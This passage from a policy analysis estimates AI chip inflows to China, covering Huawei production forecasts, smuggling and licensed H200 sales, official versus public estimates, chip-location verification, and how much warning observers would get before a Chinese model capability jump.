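| Epoch AI's later estimate | 2026 | 1.5 million |

The analysts' ranges come from IFP, converted here from B300-equivalents into Huawei's 910C chips at five to one.

The first forecast in the table came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). IDC's figure is four times that. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as referring to "production capacity". If he meant chips made entirely in China, he may have been right, because Huawei built much of its 2025 output from processors and memory stockpiled from Taiwan and South Korea. But lawmakers wanted to know how many chips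 China would have, and his figure was much too low for that.

IDC's count of 812,000 chips may be too high. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion, or only about $9,200 per chip. Blablová and Rahman put the price of the older, weaker 910B at about $16,000. At that price, Huawei would have sold about 470,000 chips, still more than twice Kessler's maximum.

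IFP's range for 2025 held up better. If half of the 812,000 chips were 910Bs and half were 910Cs, their combined computing power would fall within that range. SemiAnalysis had the highest of the 2025 estimates that IFP collected, so it came closest to IDC's count. Its estimate for 2026 was the lowest, because it expected a shortage of parts to cut Huawei's output by more than half. Epoch AI now expects output to nearly double.

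IFP was roughly right about China's memory shortage but underestimated how far Huawei could get around it. IFP calculated that China could make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips normally need, for only 275,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's figure is similar, at 240,000, though for a different chip. But Epoch AI also expects Huawei to make 750,000 chips designed for a slower kind of memory that China can produce in large quantities, and about 500,000 more with stockpiled or smuggled memory.

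US officials have also overestimated Huawei's output. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a Bloomberg report that officials had considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 when they decided to allow H200 sales. Epoch AI expects 430,000. Both this forecast and the one from June supported the government's policy at the time. In June the government was defending its export controls against the charge that China was catching up, and in December it was explaining why it would relax them.

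Forecasts for the whole Chinese industry are hard to score because analysts define AI chips differently. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136% from the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million. Comparing DIGITIMES's 2026 forecast with IDC's 2025 count would give growth of about 28% instead of 136%.

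### Revisions and recurring errors

Analysts also revise their estimates for past years, as ChinaTalk did with its 2025 smuggling figure after the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records two larger revisions in one month. On April 15, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e from its world total because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. On April 30, it added smuggled chips to its estimate for China, which raised the estimate by more than half but did not reflect any new shipments.

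China's share also depends on the world total. Epoch AI put that total at over 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and ChinaTalk was citing 20 million by April. A Chinese stock of 1.1 million H100e would be 7% of the January figure and 5.5% of the April figure.

Analysts have tended to underestimate what companies would do to get around a restriction, whether by smuggling or by redesigning a chip to use slower memory, and to overestimate how many chips governments would let through. An observer could reasonably raise estimates of smuggling and Huawei's output and lower forecasts of licensed imports. These adjustments should be small, because the record covers only about two years and a handful of forecasts.

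### Combining reports that share a source

Several reports of the same inflow can seem more convincing than they should. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that 300,000 restricted chips entered China this quarter. A newspaper then reports that they did, citing an unnamed dealer. Suppose such a report would appear 40% of the time if the chips had arrived and 10% of the time if they hadn't. It is then four times as likely in the first case, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an inflow by four:

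(10 ÷ 90) × 4 ≈ 0.44, or a probability of 31%.

A second newspaper then reports the same thing. If it found its own, equally reliable source, the odds quadruple again and the probability reaches 64%. If it spoke to the same dealer and repeated his story, the probability stays at 31%.

Usually the observer doesn't know which of these happened. If *s* is the chance that the newspapers share a source and *p* is the chance of one report, the chance of seeing both is

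*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *p*².

The observer calculates this once with *p* = 40% and once with *p* = 10%, and divides the first answer by the second:

| Chance of a shared source | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 64% |
| 10% | 9.7 | 52% |
| 50% | 5.1 | 36% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

Even a 10% chance that the two reports share a source removes more than a third of the second report's effect on the probability. At 50%, the second report hardly changes the probability. This is because two newspapers with separate sources would rarely make the same mistake, while one mistaken dealer could easily mislead both.

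Published estimates spread in the same way. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that about 660,000 H100e had been smuggled to China and that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. He took the first figure from Epoch AI and the second from IFP, as he acknowledged, so his testimony adds no evidence for either. IFP's range was eight months old when he testified. Anyone who cited the testimony, IFP and SemiAnalysis as three sources would count SemiAnalysis's estimate three times, because it is the bottom of IFP's range.

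### The smallest inflow that would stand out

An observer could look for an inflow by comparing two estimates of the stock made a quarter apart. ChinaTalk's interval implies a standard deviation, or typical error, of about 0.9 million H100e. How large a rise must be to stand out depends on how similar the errors in the two estimates are. Similarly, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the intervals for two companies' stocks may overlap only because both depend on the same uncertain total of Nvidia chips, and that the overlap may disappear once that total is fixed.

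If an analyst overestimates the number of old A100s in both quarters by the same amount, that error cancels out of the difference. The smallest rise that chance errors would produce less than 5% of the time is about

1.645 × 0.9 million × √(2 × (1 − correlation)),

where a correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

| Correlation between the errors | Smallest rise that stands out, H100e |
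|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 million |
| 0.5 | 1.5 million |
| 0.9 | 670,000 |
| 0.98 | 300,000 |

An inflow of 300,000 H200s would stand out only if almost all of the error in the estimates stayed the same from one quarter to the next. Even then, an observer would miss an inflow of that size about half the time. An inflow would have to be twice as large for the observer to catch it 95% of the time.

The official Chinese totals are more useful for detecting an inflow. They grew by an average of about 370,000 H100e a quarter between June 2025 and September 2026, with a standard deviation of about 110,000. With so few quarters, growth would have to exceed the average by about 260,000 H100e to be unusual. An extra 300,000 H200s would just exceed that threshold if officials counted them promptly. But a good quarter for Huawei could produce the same rise, since Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's contribution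 in 2026 averages 220,000 H100e a quarter.

Whether an inflow would exceed ChinaTalk's current estimates also depends on its route. Legal purchases would have to rise by about 110,000 H100e from the median to exceed the top of their interval, compared with 770,000 for rented computing and 890,000 for smuggled chips. An extra 300,000 H200s bought legally would therefore make ChinaTalk's estimate of legal purchases clearly out of date, while the same number smuggled in would leave the smuggling total well within its interval.

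Observers could detect smaller inflows by using the same method every quarter and recalculating earlier quarters whenever the method changes. Nvidia recalculated earlier quarters when it began assigning revenue by customers' headquarters. Without recalculation, Epoch AI's addition of smuggled chips to its estimate in April would look like 660,000 H100e arriving in a single month.

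## What governments can see that outsiders cannot

An inflow too small to stand out in public estimates could be obvious to an official who can look up the buyer's name. The US government has the same accounts, trade tables and model reports as everyone else, plus records that companies must hand over and intelligence that it keeps secret. This extra information can bear on whether chips arrived in China, where they are now, or who is using them:

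| Information | Arrival | Location | Use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | Planned | Planned | Planned | Smugglers don't apply |
| Export filings and full customs records | Yes | First recipient | No | False descriptions, later resales |
| Compelled company records | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Officials must know which company to ask |
| On-site checks | No | On the day | Partly | Few inspectors, staged sites |
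| Intercepted communications | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Fragments, hard to turn into totals |
| Human sources | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | May lie or know only one deal |
| Classified imagery | Rarely | Large sites | Power use | Can't identify chips indoors |

Of these sources, licence applications give the most detail about legal sales. Under the January 2026 rule on H200s, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to list any remote users headquartered in China and to describe how the buyer will screen its own customers. Officials can therefore learn which companies plan to rent the chips as well as which one will own them.

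When goods leave the United States, the exporter also files a record that names the recipient. Licensed H200s have to pass through the United States, so officials could add up these filings to check whether 600,000 really went to Hong Kong. But a server sent from Taiwan to Malaysia creates no American export filing, so American officials need help from the governments of Taiwan and Malaysia to trace it. Foreign governments can also make arrests. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of servers shipped to Malaysia, enough for about 11,000 H100s.

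Officials sometimes track shipments directly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some AI chip shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) lists Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers involved. According to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, the authorities used trackers only in selected shipments already under investigation, so the trackers can't show how much smuggling happens overall.

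Little is public about what intelligence agencies know. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) argued that the agencies could map smuggling networks and warn of shipments in advance, but that their link to the bureau was weak. That link ran through a unit that mainly helped to review licence applications, and hardly anyone applied to export banned chips. The unit is more useful now that companies apply for H200 licences, but smugglers still don't apply for them.

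### Few officers and limited reporting

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers, who inspect sites abroad for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covering all of East, South and South-East Asia. That month the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that he wanted to raise the worldwide number from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In February 2026 the Lokmat Times reported that a congresswoman still put the worldwide number at 11. Kessler (2026) said in his July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. BIS may have hired more people after February, or Kessler may have counted staff who don't inspect sites.

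The Bureau of Industry and Security's budget has grown by less than it asked for. The bureau requested $303 million for fiscal 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). It received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, which puts its fiscal 2027 request at $450 million. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Kessler said enforcement staff already had more leads than they could handle, so the bureau could miss an inflow even if somebody had reported it. More money may take time to help. The congressional watchdog GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one in 2016.

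American law also gives companies little reason to find out where their chips end up. Grunewald and Fist explain that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. The bureau can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to. Grunewald and Fist proposed that anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled items abroad should have to notify the bureau within a month. An item can be a whole server, so this rule wouldn't have covered the 74 servers that Taiwanese prosecutors say reached China, even if they had gone in a single shipment.

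The United States still has no general duty of this kind, but the November 2026 rule's licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries also cover resales within those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The five countries don't include Japan, through which eight of the 74 servers passed.

The same rule's limit is about 760 H100s, so Chinese companies would need about 400 unconnected data centres to rent 300,000 H100s without a licence. That is low enough to catch a large inflow if providers identify their customers correctly. But Morrison Foerster explain that the requirement depends on what the seller knows, and a customer could avoid it by hiding its owner well.

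Officials know least about resale inside China. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments restrict the bureau's investigations there, and an inspector can't visit smuggled chips without an address. Outsiders can see some of this market for themselves. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who gave their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 on cards, so the total would be

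(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400 chips.

This is a weak estimate, because many sellers gave no quantity and some listings may be fake or advertise the same chips.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip could help to prove its own location. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2.

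If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be less than 200 km from that server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if somebody has copied its secret key to another machine.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends combining pings with physical inspections. It concludes that this system would generate leads at a feasible cost, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. A chip that stops answering pings may be in China, broken or still in its box. A ping also can't identify who is renting the chip. For this reason, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from a Washington policy institute, treats checks on location, users and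 uses as separate tasks.

Inspectors can check a sample of a site's servers instead of all of them. If a tenth are missing, 29 servers picked at random from the sales records have a 95% chance of including at least one missing server (1 − 0.9²⁹). This works only if inspectors can tell real servers from dummies and arrive before the owner can bring in replacements.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. The vote was 42–0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor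 Industry Association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but that Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster it could implement them. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing.

The bill isn't law yet. Its supporters want it in the annual defence bill, and on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for that package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Even if it passes this month, the Commerce Department could take a year to impose the requirement. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March text lets the department choose "periodic" audits instead of pings and doesn't require inspections to be random or unannounced.

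A separate bill would reward people who report export violations. The Senate passed it in May, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and it then went to the House. Insiders could be especially useful for tracing resales, because they may know the final buyer. Grunewald and Fist suggest following a financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty, which would be $30 million to $90 million for a $300 million penalty.

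### Officials' figures and open estimates

Officials have more information than outsiders, but the figures they have released about China's chips haven't been consistently better:

| Subject | Officials | Open sources | Who was earlier | Who was nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | At most 200,000 (June 2025) | Parts for 750,000 to 1.1 million (June 2025) | Same month | Open sources |
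| Huawei chips, 2026 | "A few million" (December 2025) | 310,000–800,000 (October 2025) | Open sources | Probably open sources |
| DeepSeek's H100s | "Large volumes" (June 2025) | 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H100s (January 2025) | Open sources | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek's Blackwells | Used for its next model (February 2026) | Several thousand (December 2025) | Open sources | Both right about the type |
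| H200s delivered to China | "Very small" quantity (July 2026) | About 10,000 each for two companies (August 2026) | Officials | Open sources gave numbers |

Kessler's ceiling, in the first row, may have left out chips with parts made abroad, and that difference in definition can matter a lot. The same month, Grunewald and Fist cited reports that TSMC had made 2 to 3 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, for Huawei. A 910C uses two dies, and they assumed that 75% of chips survive packaging. Two million dies would then yield 750,000 chips, and three million would yield 1.1 million. Huawei could use those dies over several years, but IDC's later count of 812,000 chips was much closer to this range than to Kessler's ceiling.

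Epoch AI's latest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 1.2 million 910Cs. The highest open forecast in the table was about a third below that estimate. The figure that officials considered was two and a half times the estimate, if "a few million" meant three million.

The official claims about DeepSeek came from unnamed people who gave no evidence. The February claim about Blackwells also shows how one source can look like two. Bill Huizenga, who chairs a House subcommittee that oversees export controls, cited Reuters' account of the claim at a hearing the next day, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). The second confirmation came not from his remarks but from fingerprints later found in DeepSeek's models.

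Officials were the first to disclose the H200 deliveries, perhaps because these were licensed sales. Legis1 describes the July hearing, held five weeks before the Financial Times' report, as the first official confirmation that shipments had begun.

Journalists have often been the first to describe smuggling methods and routes. Grunewald and Fist retell a report by The Information that a Chinese buyer ordered 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian shell company, and that a broker rented space in a data centre to fool Nvidia's inspectors, then sent the chips to China. American prosecutors alleged a similar deception in the Supermicro case in March 2026, at least nine months after those reports. The Financial Times also reported that Supermicro servers were going through Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia to Hong Kong, more than a year before Taiwanese prosecutors described some of the same routes.

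Government investigators have been better than outsiders at finding large purchases. No public estimate had identified the $2.5 billion of purchases described in the Supermicro indictment. The Commerce Department also began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, two years before C4ADS published its study of the company's ownership. The dates of charges don't show when officials first knew about a scheme, because officials may stay silent for months while they build a case.

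### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 show how wrong a government with secret sources can be. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and American intelligence agencies tried to work out how many it would soon have ready to launch. Their declassified National Intelligence Estimates give these figures for mid-1961 or soon after:

| Date of estimate | Soviet missiles or launchers ready |
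|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |

The true number was probably about four, so the first estimate was 35 to 50 times too high.

US intelligence agencies tracked Soviet missile tests, but their spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Analysts filled the gap with judgements about what Soviet factories could build and what Soviet leaders would want. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, favoured higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. The estimates fell sharply after satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, had photographed most of the likely launch areas. Once coverage was that wide, finding no missiles was good evidence that few existed.

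Secret evidence about chip smuggling is probably incomplete, as the spy planes' photographs were. An informant may expose one shipment but can't show that there were no others. Better satellites would help less than they did in 1961, because early missiles needed large, distinctive launch sites, while chips can fit inside an ordinary data centre. Checks on chips' locations would come closer to full coverage, but only for chips that support them.

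### Whether to publish official estimates

Secrecy also kept the public from correcting the missile estimates. President Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead, but much of his evidence came from secret flights, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's, without mentioning the satellites. Publishing a conclusion can do harm even when the source stays hidden. Some historians think that by exposing Soviet weakness, Gilpatric's speech helped push the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba.

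Official estimates of China's chips, even minimums, would let outsiders test their own estimates. In a rough calculation, Epoch AI assumes that the smuggling that has come to light, about 153,000 H100e, is between 10% and 80% of the total. If officials announced that they knew of at least 400,000 smuggled H100e, the public cases could be no more than 38% of the total, which would rule out the lowest estimates. Officials would also have to define what they were counting, and such a definition might have prevented the confusion over Kessler's figure for Huawei.

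The risk of disclosure depends on how detailed and recent the figures are. If officials named a data centre in Inner Mongolia, its owner could start looking for an informant. Brokers might learn from a monthly smuggling total whether investigators had noticed a new route. Early disclosure could also ruin a prosecution. Even totals for legal sales could expose a company's purchases when there are only a few buyers.

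Governments could most safely publish the number of H200s exported under licence, at least a quarter after the chips left. Nvidia's revenue already gives outsiders a rough idea of how many it sold, so the total would reveal little about American sources. It could also largely settle the dispute over Hong Kong. An annual estimate of smuggling, given as a range, would be riskier but could still be worthwhile if officials based it on several sources and withheld the routes.

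## How much warning there would be before a capability jump

An estimate of chip arrivals is most useful if it comes before the models that the chips make possible. Warning time measures how far ahead it comes:

warning time = capability delay − recognition delay.

The capability delay and the recognition delay both start when the chips arrive. The capability delay lasts until a stronger model appears, and includes installing the chips, training the model, post-training it and preparing its release. The recognition delay lasts until outside observers realise that an unusual number of chips has arrived, and includes the wait for evidence to be published and the time needed to analyse it.

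If the model appears nine months after the chips arrive and observers notice the chips after two months, they have seven months to respond. If they take eleven months to notice the chips, the model appears two months before they do.

How early an inflow is recognized depends on how much proof a decision needs. The evidence can be strong enough to justify a cheap response, such as buying a satellite image, well before a capability jump, but not strong enough to justify sanctions until the jump has happened.

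### How long recognition has taken

Official trade figures come out fairly quickly. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin, December 2025* (2026) was released 20 days after the month ended, on January 20. Analysts can also spot a change quickly if it is large enough. The researcher Lennart Heim noticed the jump in Taiwan's March 2025 exports to Malaysia, and Tom's Hardware reported it before mid-May, when a new American rule was due to take effect.

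Company accounts take longer because they cover a whole quarter. Nvidia reported its October 2026 quarter 23 days after it closed, so a chip sold on the first day, July 27, went unreported for 113 days.

Hidden shipments have taken much longer to come to light:

| Evidence | Period covered | Made public | Delay from first event | Delay from last event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian trade bulletin | December 2025 | January 20, 2026 | 50 days | 20 days |
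| Nvidia's quarterly results | July 27 – October 25, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 113 days | 23 days |
| Chinese engineers using chips in Malaysia | March 2025 | June 2025 | 3 months | 3 months |
| C4ADS's search of Chinese tenders | July 2025 – January 2026 | September 9, 2026 | 14 months | 8 months |
| Supermicro servers sent to China | Late April – mid-May 2025 | March 19, 2026 | 11 months | 10 months |
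| Gap between Chinese and Malaysian records | 2024–25 | September 17, 2026 | 32 months | 8 months |

In the last case, most of the delay came after the data were published. Juniewicz published her comparison 240 days after Malaysia released its December 2025 totals. Detailed figures for servers may have come out somewhat later than the totals, but an analyst who repeated the comparison every month could probably have found the gap while it was still growing. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), C4ADS's study of smuggling routes, also relied on tenders that buyers had published months earlier.

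The Supermicro servers could have been discovered sooner. According to the Department of Justice, the company audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, about three months after the spring shipments, but the defendants had filled it with dummy servers. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department also put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. Officials therefore had more warning than the public.

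The stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong was recognized faster. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported an American official's July 14 testimony that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. Reuters reported the stockpile of 600,000 on November 5. If both accounts are right, an average of more than 5,000 chips a day arrived between those dates, and the public learned of them within 16 weeks of the first large deliveries.

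Satellite searches for the installed chips would probably not speed up recognition. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific data centres, although it had traced 15.7 million to an owner.

### How long a new model takes

The fastest well-documented large cluster is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built it in 122 days, then took another 92 to double it to 200,000 chips. Chips presumably arrived throughout both periods, so many must have been installed in less time than either figure. The speed was unusual. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* explains that xAI reused a closed Electrolux factory, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that comparable clusters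 took other companies about 15 months.

Huawei also moved quickly at Horinger, where it finished its second AI building and started running it within 68 days of a satellite image that showed a crane still over the building. Epoch AI assumed that chips were in use there about four months after they were sold.

The length of a training run is easier to establish. DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours equal about 57 days of training on its 2,048 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that took 57 days in late 2024 would take about 110 days now. Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods.

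Developers seldom announce when training ends, but news reports indicate roughly when it ended for DeepSeek-V4. On February 23, 2026, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model and might release it the following week. Firstpost reported that month that Huawei had early access so that it would have several weeks to tune its software. DeepSeek released V4 in April, at least five weeks after the main training ended, and probably two months or more.

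Adding up these stages gives a rough range for the capability delay of a large cluster:

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery to operation | 3 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| Main training run | 2 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Post-training and release | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| Total | 6 months | 9 months | 27 months |

The slow total is unlikely, because a developer that had waited 15 months for a building would probably not choose the longest possible training run. The one-month figure for post-training and release is a guess at how quickly a hurried developer could do both.

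### If Beijing admitted the Hong Kong stockpile

If the reported 600,000 H200s are real and Beijing lets them all into the mainland at once, they would add 600,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. They would raise China's official computing total by about 23%.

One developer with 100,000 of the chips could do a training run of

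100,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 40% ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the developer achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed, training compute would total about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 93 times that of DeepSeek-V3 and 32 times that of V4-Pro. The total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 30% of peak speed and 3.8 × 10²⁶ at 50%.

A cluster of 100,000 H200s would no longer be exceptional. Colossus reached that size in September 2024, when it was the world's largest AI data centre, and the record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Even all 600,000 chips in one place would have about half the computing power of Colossus 2, now the largest.

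The US licences reportedly allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, so one company could assemble such a cluster. But if Beijing divided the stockpile equally among ten buyers, each would get 60,000, enough for a 90-day run about 56 times the size of V3's.

The developer would also need much more training text. If it increased V4-Pro's active parameters and training data by the same factor, almost six, the new model would have about 280 billion active parameters and train on about 190 trillion tokens. Collecting or generating that much useful text might take longer than installing the chips.

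Power would probably be easier to find on the mainland than in Hong Kong. The whole stockpile would need only about 3% of the data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis tracks in China, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of that capacity is free and suitable for AI servers.

### Dated timelines for three routes

The next table compares this licensed inflow with two smaller ones of 100,000 H200s each, one smuggled and one rented abroad. In all three cases, the chips become available on March 1, 2027, and a developer uses 100,000 of them for a 90-day run. The overseas chips are already installed when the Chinese tenant gets access to them.

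| | Licensed | Smuggled | Overseas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips available | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
| Cluster running | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
| Main training ends | September 29, 2027 | September 29, 2027 | May 30, 2027 |
| Model released | Late November 2027 | Late November 2027 | Late July 2027 |
| Inflow recognised | April 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | June 1, 2027 |
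| Warning time | 8 months | −1 month | 2 months |
| Warning time, fast case | 5 months | −4 months | 0 |
| Warning time, slow case | 26 months | 17 months | 9 months |

For the licensed inflow, the table is based on the assumption that reporters find out within a month, as they seem to have done with the first H200 deliveries in August 2026. Someone who waited for Nvidia's accounts would learn of any new sales in late May and have about six months of warning.

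The estimate for the smuggled inflow assumes the ten-month detection delay of the Supermicro case, but reporters could shorten that considerably. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported on smuggled chips that dealers had sold since April, a delay of three months or less. A similar report on the March 2027 inflow would come about six months before the capability jump, instead of one month after it.

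A smuggled cluster might also take longer to assemble than a licensed one. At the pace of the Supermicro shipments in spring 2025, 100,000 chips would take almost six months to arrive.

Renting chips overseas involves the shortest capability delay because the data centre's owner has already installed them. Epoch AI puts the lead time for renting chips at close to zero, compared with one to two years for building a data centre. It was considering rentals of up to a few thousand chips, but much larger ones are possible. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance.

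The three-month recognition delay for the overseas case is based on the Chinese engineers' trip to Malaysia in March 2025, which Fortune reported in June. A future tenant might be harder to spot, because the November 2026 rule gives unlicensed tenants a reason to hide.

### What shortens the warning

A developer with empty racks and spare power can skip most of the installation delay. It may not need to start a new training run either, since Epoch AI thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run already in progress. In that case the model might appear only weeks after the chips arrive.

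More chips can also shorten a training run of the same size. ByteDance and Tencent had each reportedly received 10,000 H200s by August. In theory, that many chips running at 40% of peak speed could repeat V4-Pro's training in about 28 days.

New chips can also be used to improve an existing model through reinforcement learning, which shortens the warning because it doesn't require a new main training run. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, released in November 2026, starts from the same random numbers as K3, released in July, so K3.1-Pro may be K3 with more post-training. If so, Moonshot produced a new flagship in four months without training one from scratch. If installation takes four months, and reinforcement learning and release preparation take one month each, the licensed inflow would give five months of warning instead of eight.

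Serving agents requires no training, so developers could start using the chips for it as soon as they were installed. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its H800 servers in 2025, the other 500,000 H200s from Hong Kong could produce about 80 trillion tokens a day, almost 500 times DeepSeek's output on the day it described. Developers could run far more agents at once or let each one reason for longer. Even if Beijing reserved the H200s for training, that would free other Nvidia chips to serve agents.

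An inflow may also be too small to notice yet large enough to train a leading Chinese model. Unemployment Labs estimates that five recent models trained on Blackwells needed between about 500 and 3,000 chips each. Its best estimates total about 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100e, which is 3% of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. At the pace of the Supermicro shipments, enough chips to train V4-Pro would have arrived in about four days.

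### What lengthens it

If a company has to build a data centre before it can use its chips, observers gain a year or more of warning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Satellites can photograph the construction.

Restrictions on where companies may use their chips also delay a capability jump. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The delay has no definite end while the chips are in storage in Hong Kong.

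If Beijing admits the chips on March 1, public reports of the stockpile will have given observers almost four months' notice, bringing the total warning before a late-November model to nearly 13 months. The reports show only that an inflow is possible, and Beijing may never allow it. But observers can already prepare by recording dealers' prices, taking satellite images of sites with spare capacity, and following Hong Kong's exports to the mainland.

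Monthly comparisons of trade records would help most with smuggling. Servers containing 100,000 H200s are worth about $3.5 billion. If they all went through Malaysia over three months and Chinese importers declared them as servers, the gap between the two countries' records would grow by about $1.2 billion a month, nine times its 2024–25 average. An analyst with detailed figures from both countries could notice this by late spring, about six months before the model appeared. The advantage would disappear if the importers used another customs code or the smugglers chose another route.

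Longer training runs would also give more warning, but only if the developer starts training after the chips arrive and wants a much larger model. A developer in a hurry can choose a shorter run.

### Whether a released model is the first reliable signal

Some observers might prefer to wait for a model, since shipment reports are often anonymous and a model is something they can test. DeepSeek-V4 shows what they would have gained and lost by doing so:

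| Date | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Financial Times reports that dealers in China are selling B200s widely |
| December 2025 | The Information reports that DeepSeek has several thousand Blackwells |
| February 2026 | An American official says DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwells |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 |
| November 2026 | Unemployment Labs publishes evidence of Blackwells in V4's parameters |

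The Information's report came about four months before the model's release, and the official's statement came about two months before. Neither included evidence that outsiders could check, but the report was enough to justify a small investigation in December.

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that V4's technical report, unlike V3's, doesn't name the training chips. When V4 was released, Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which the later analysis makes very unlikely. The mistake is understandable, because DeepSeek had prepared the model to run on Huawei hardware. The American official had also expected DeepSeek to credit Huawei publicly, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

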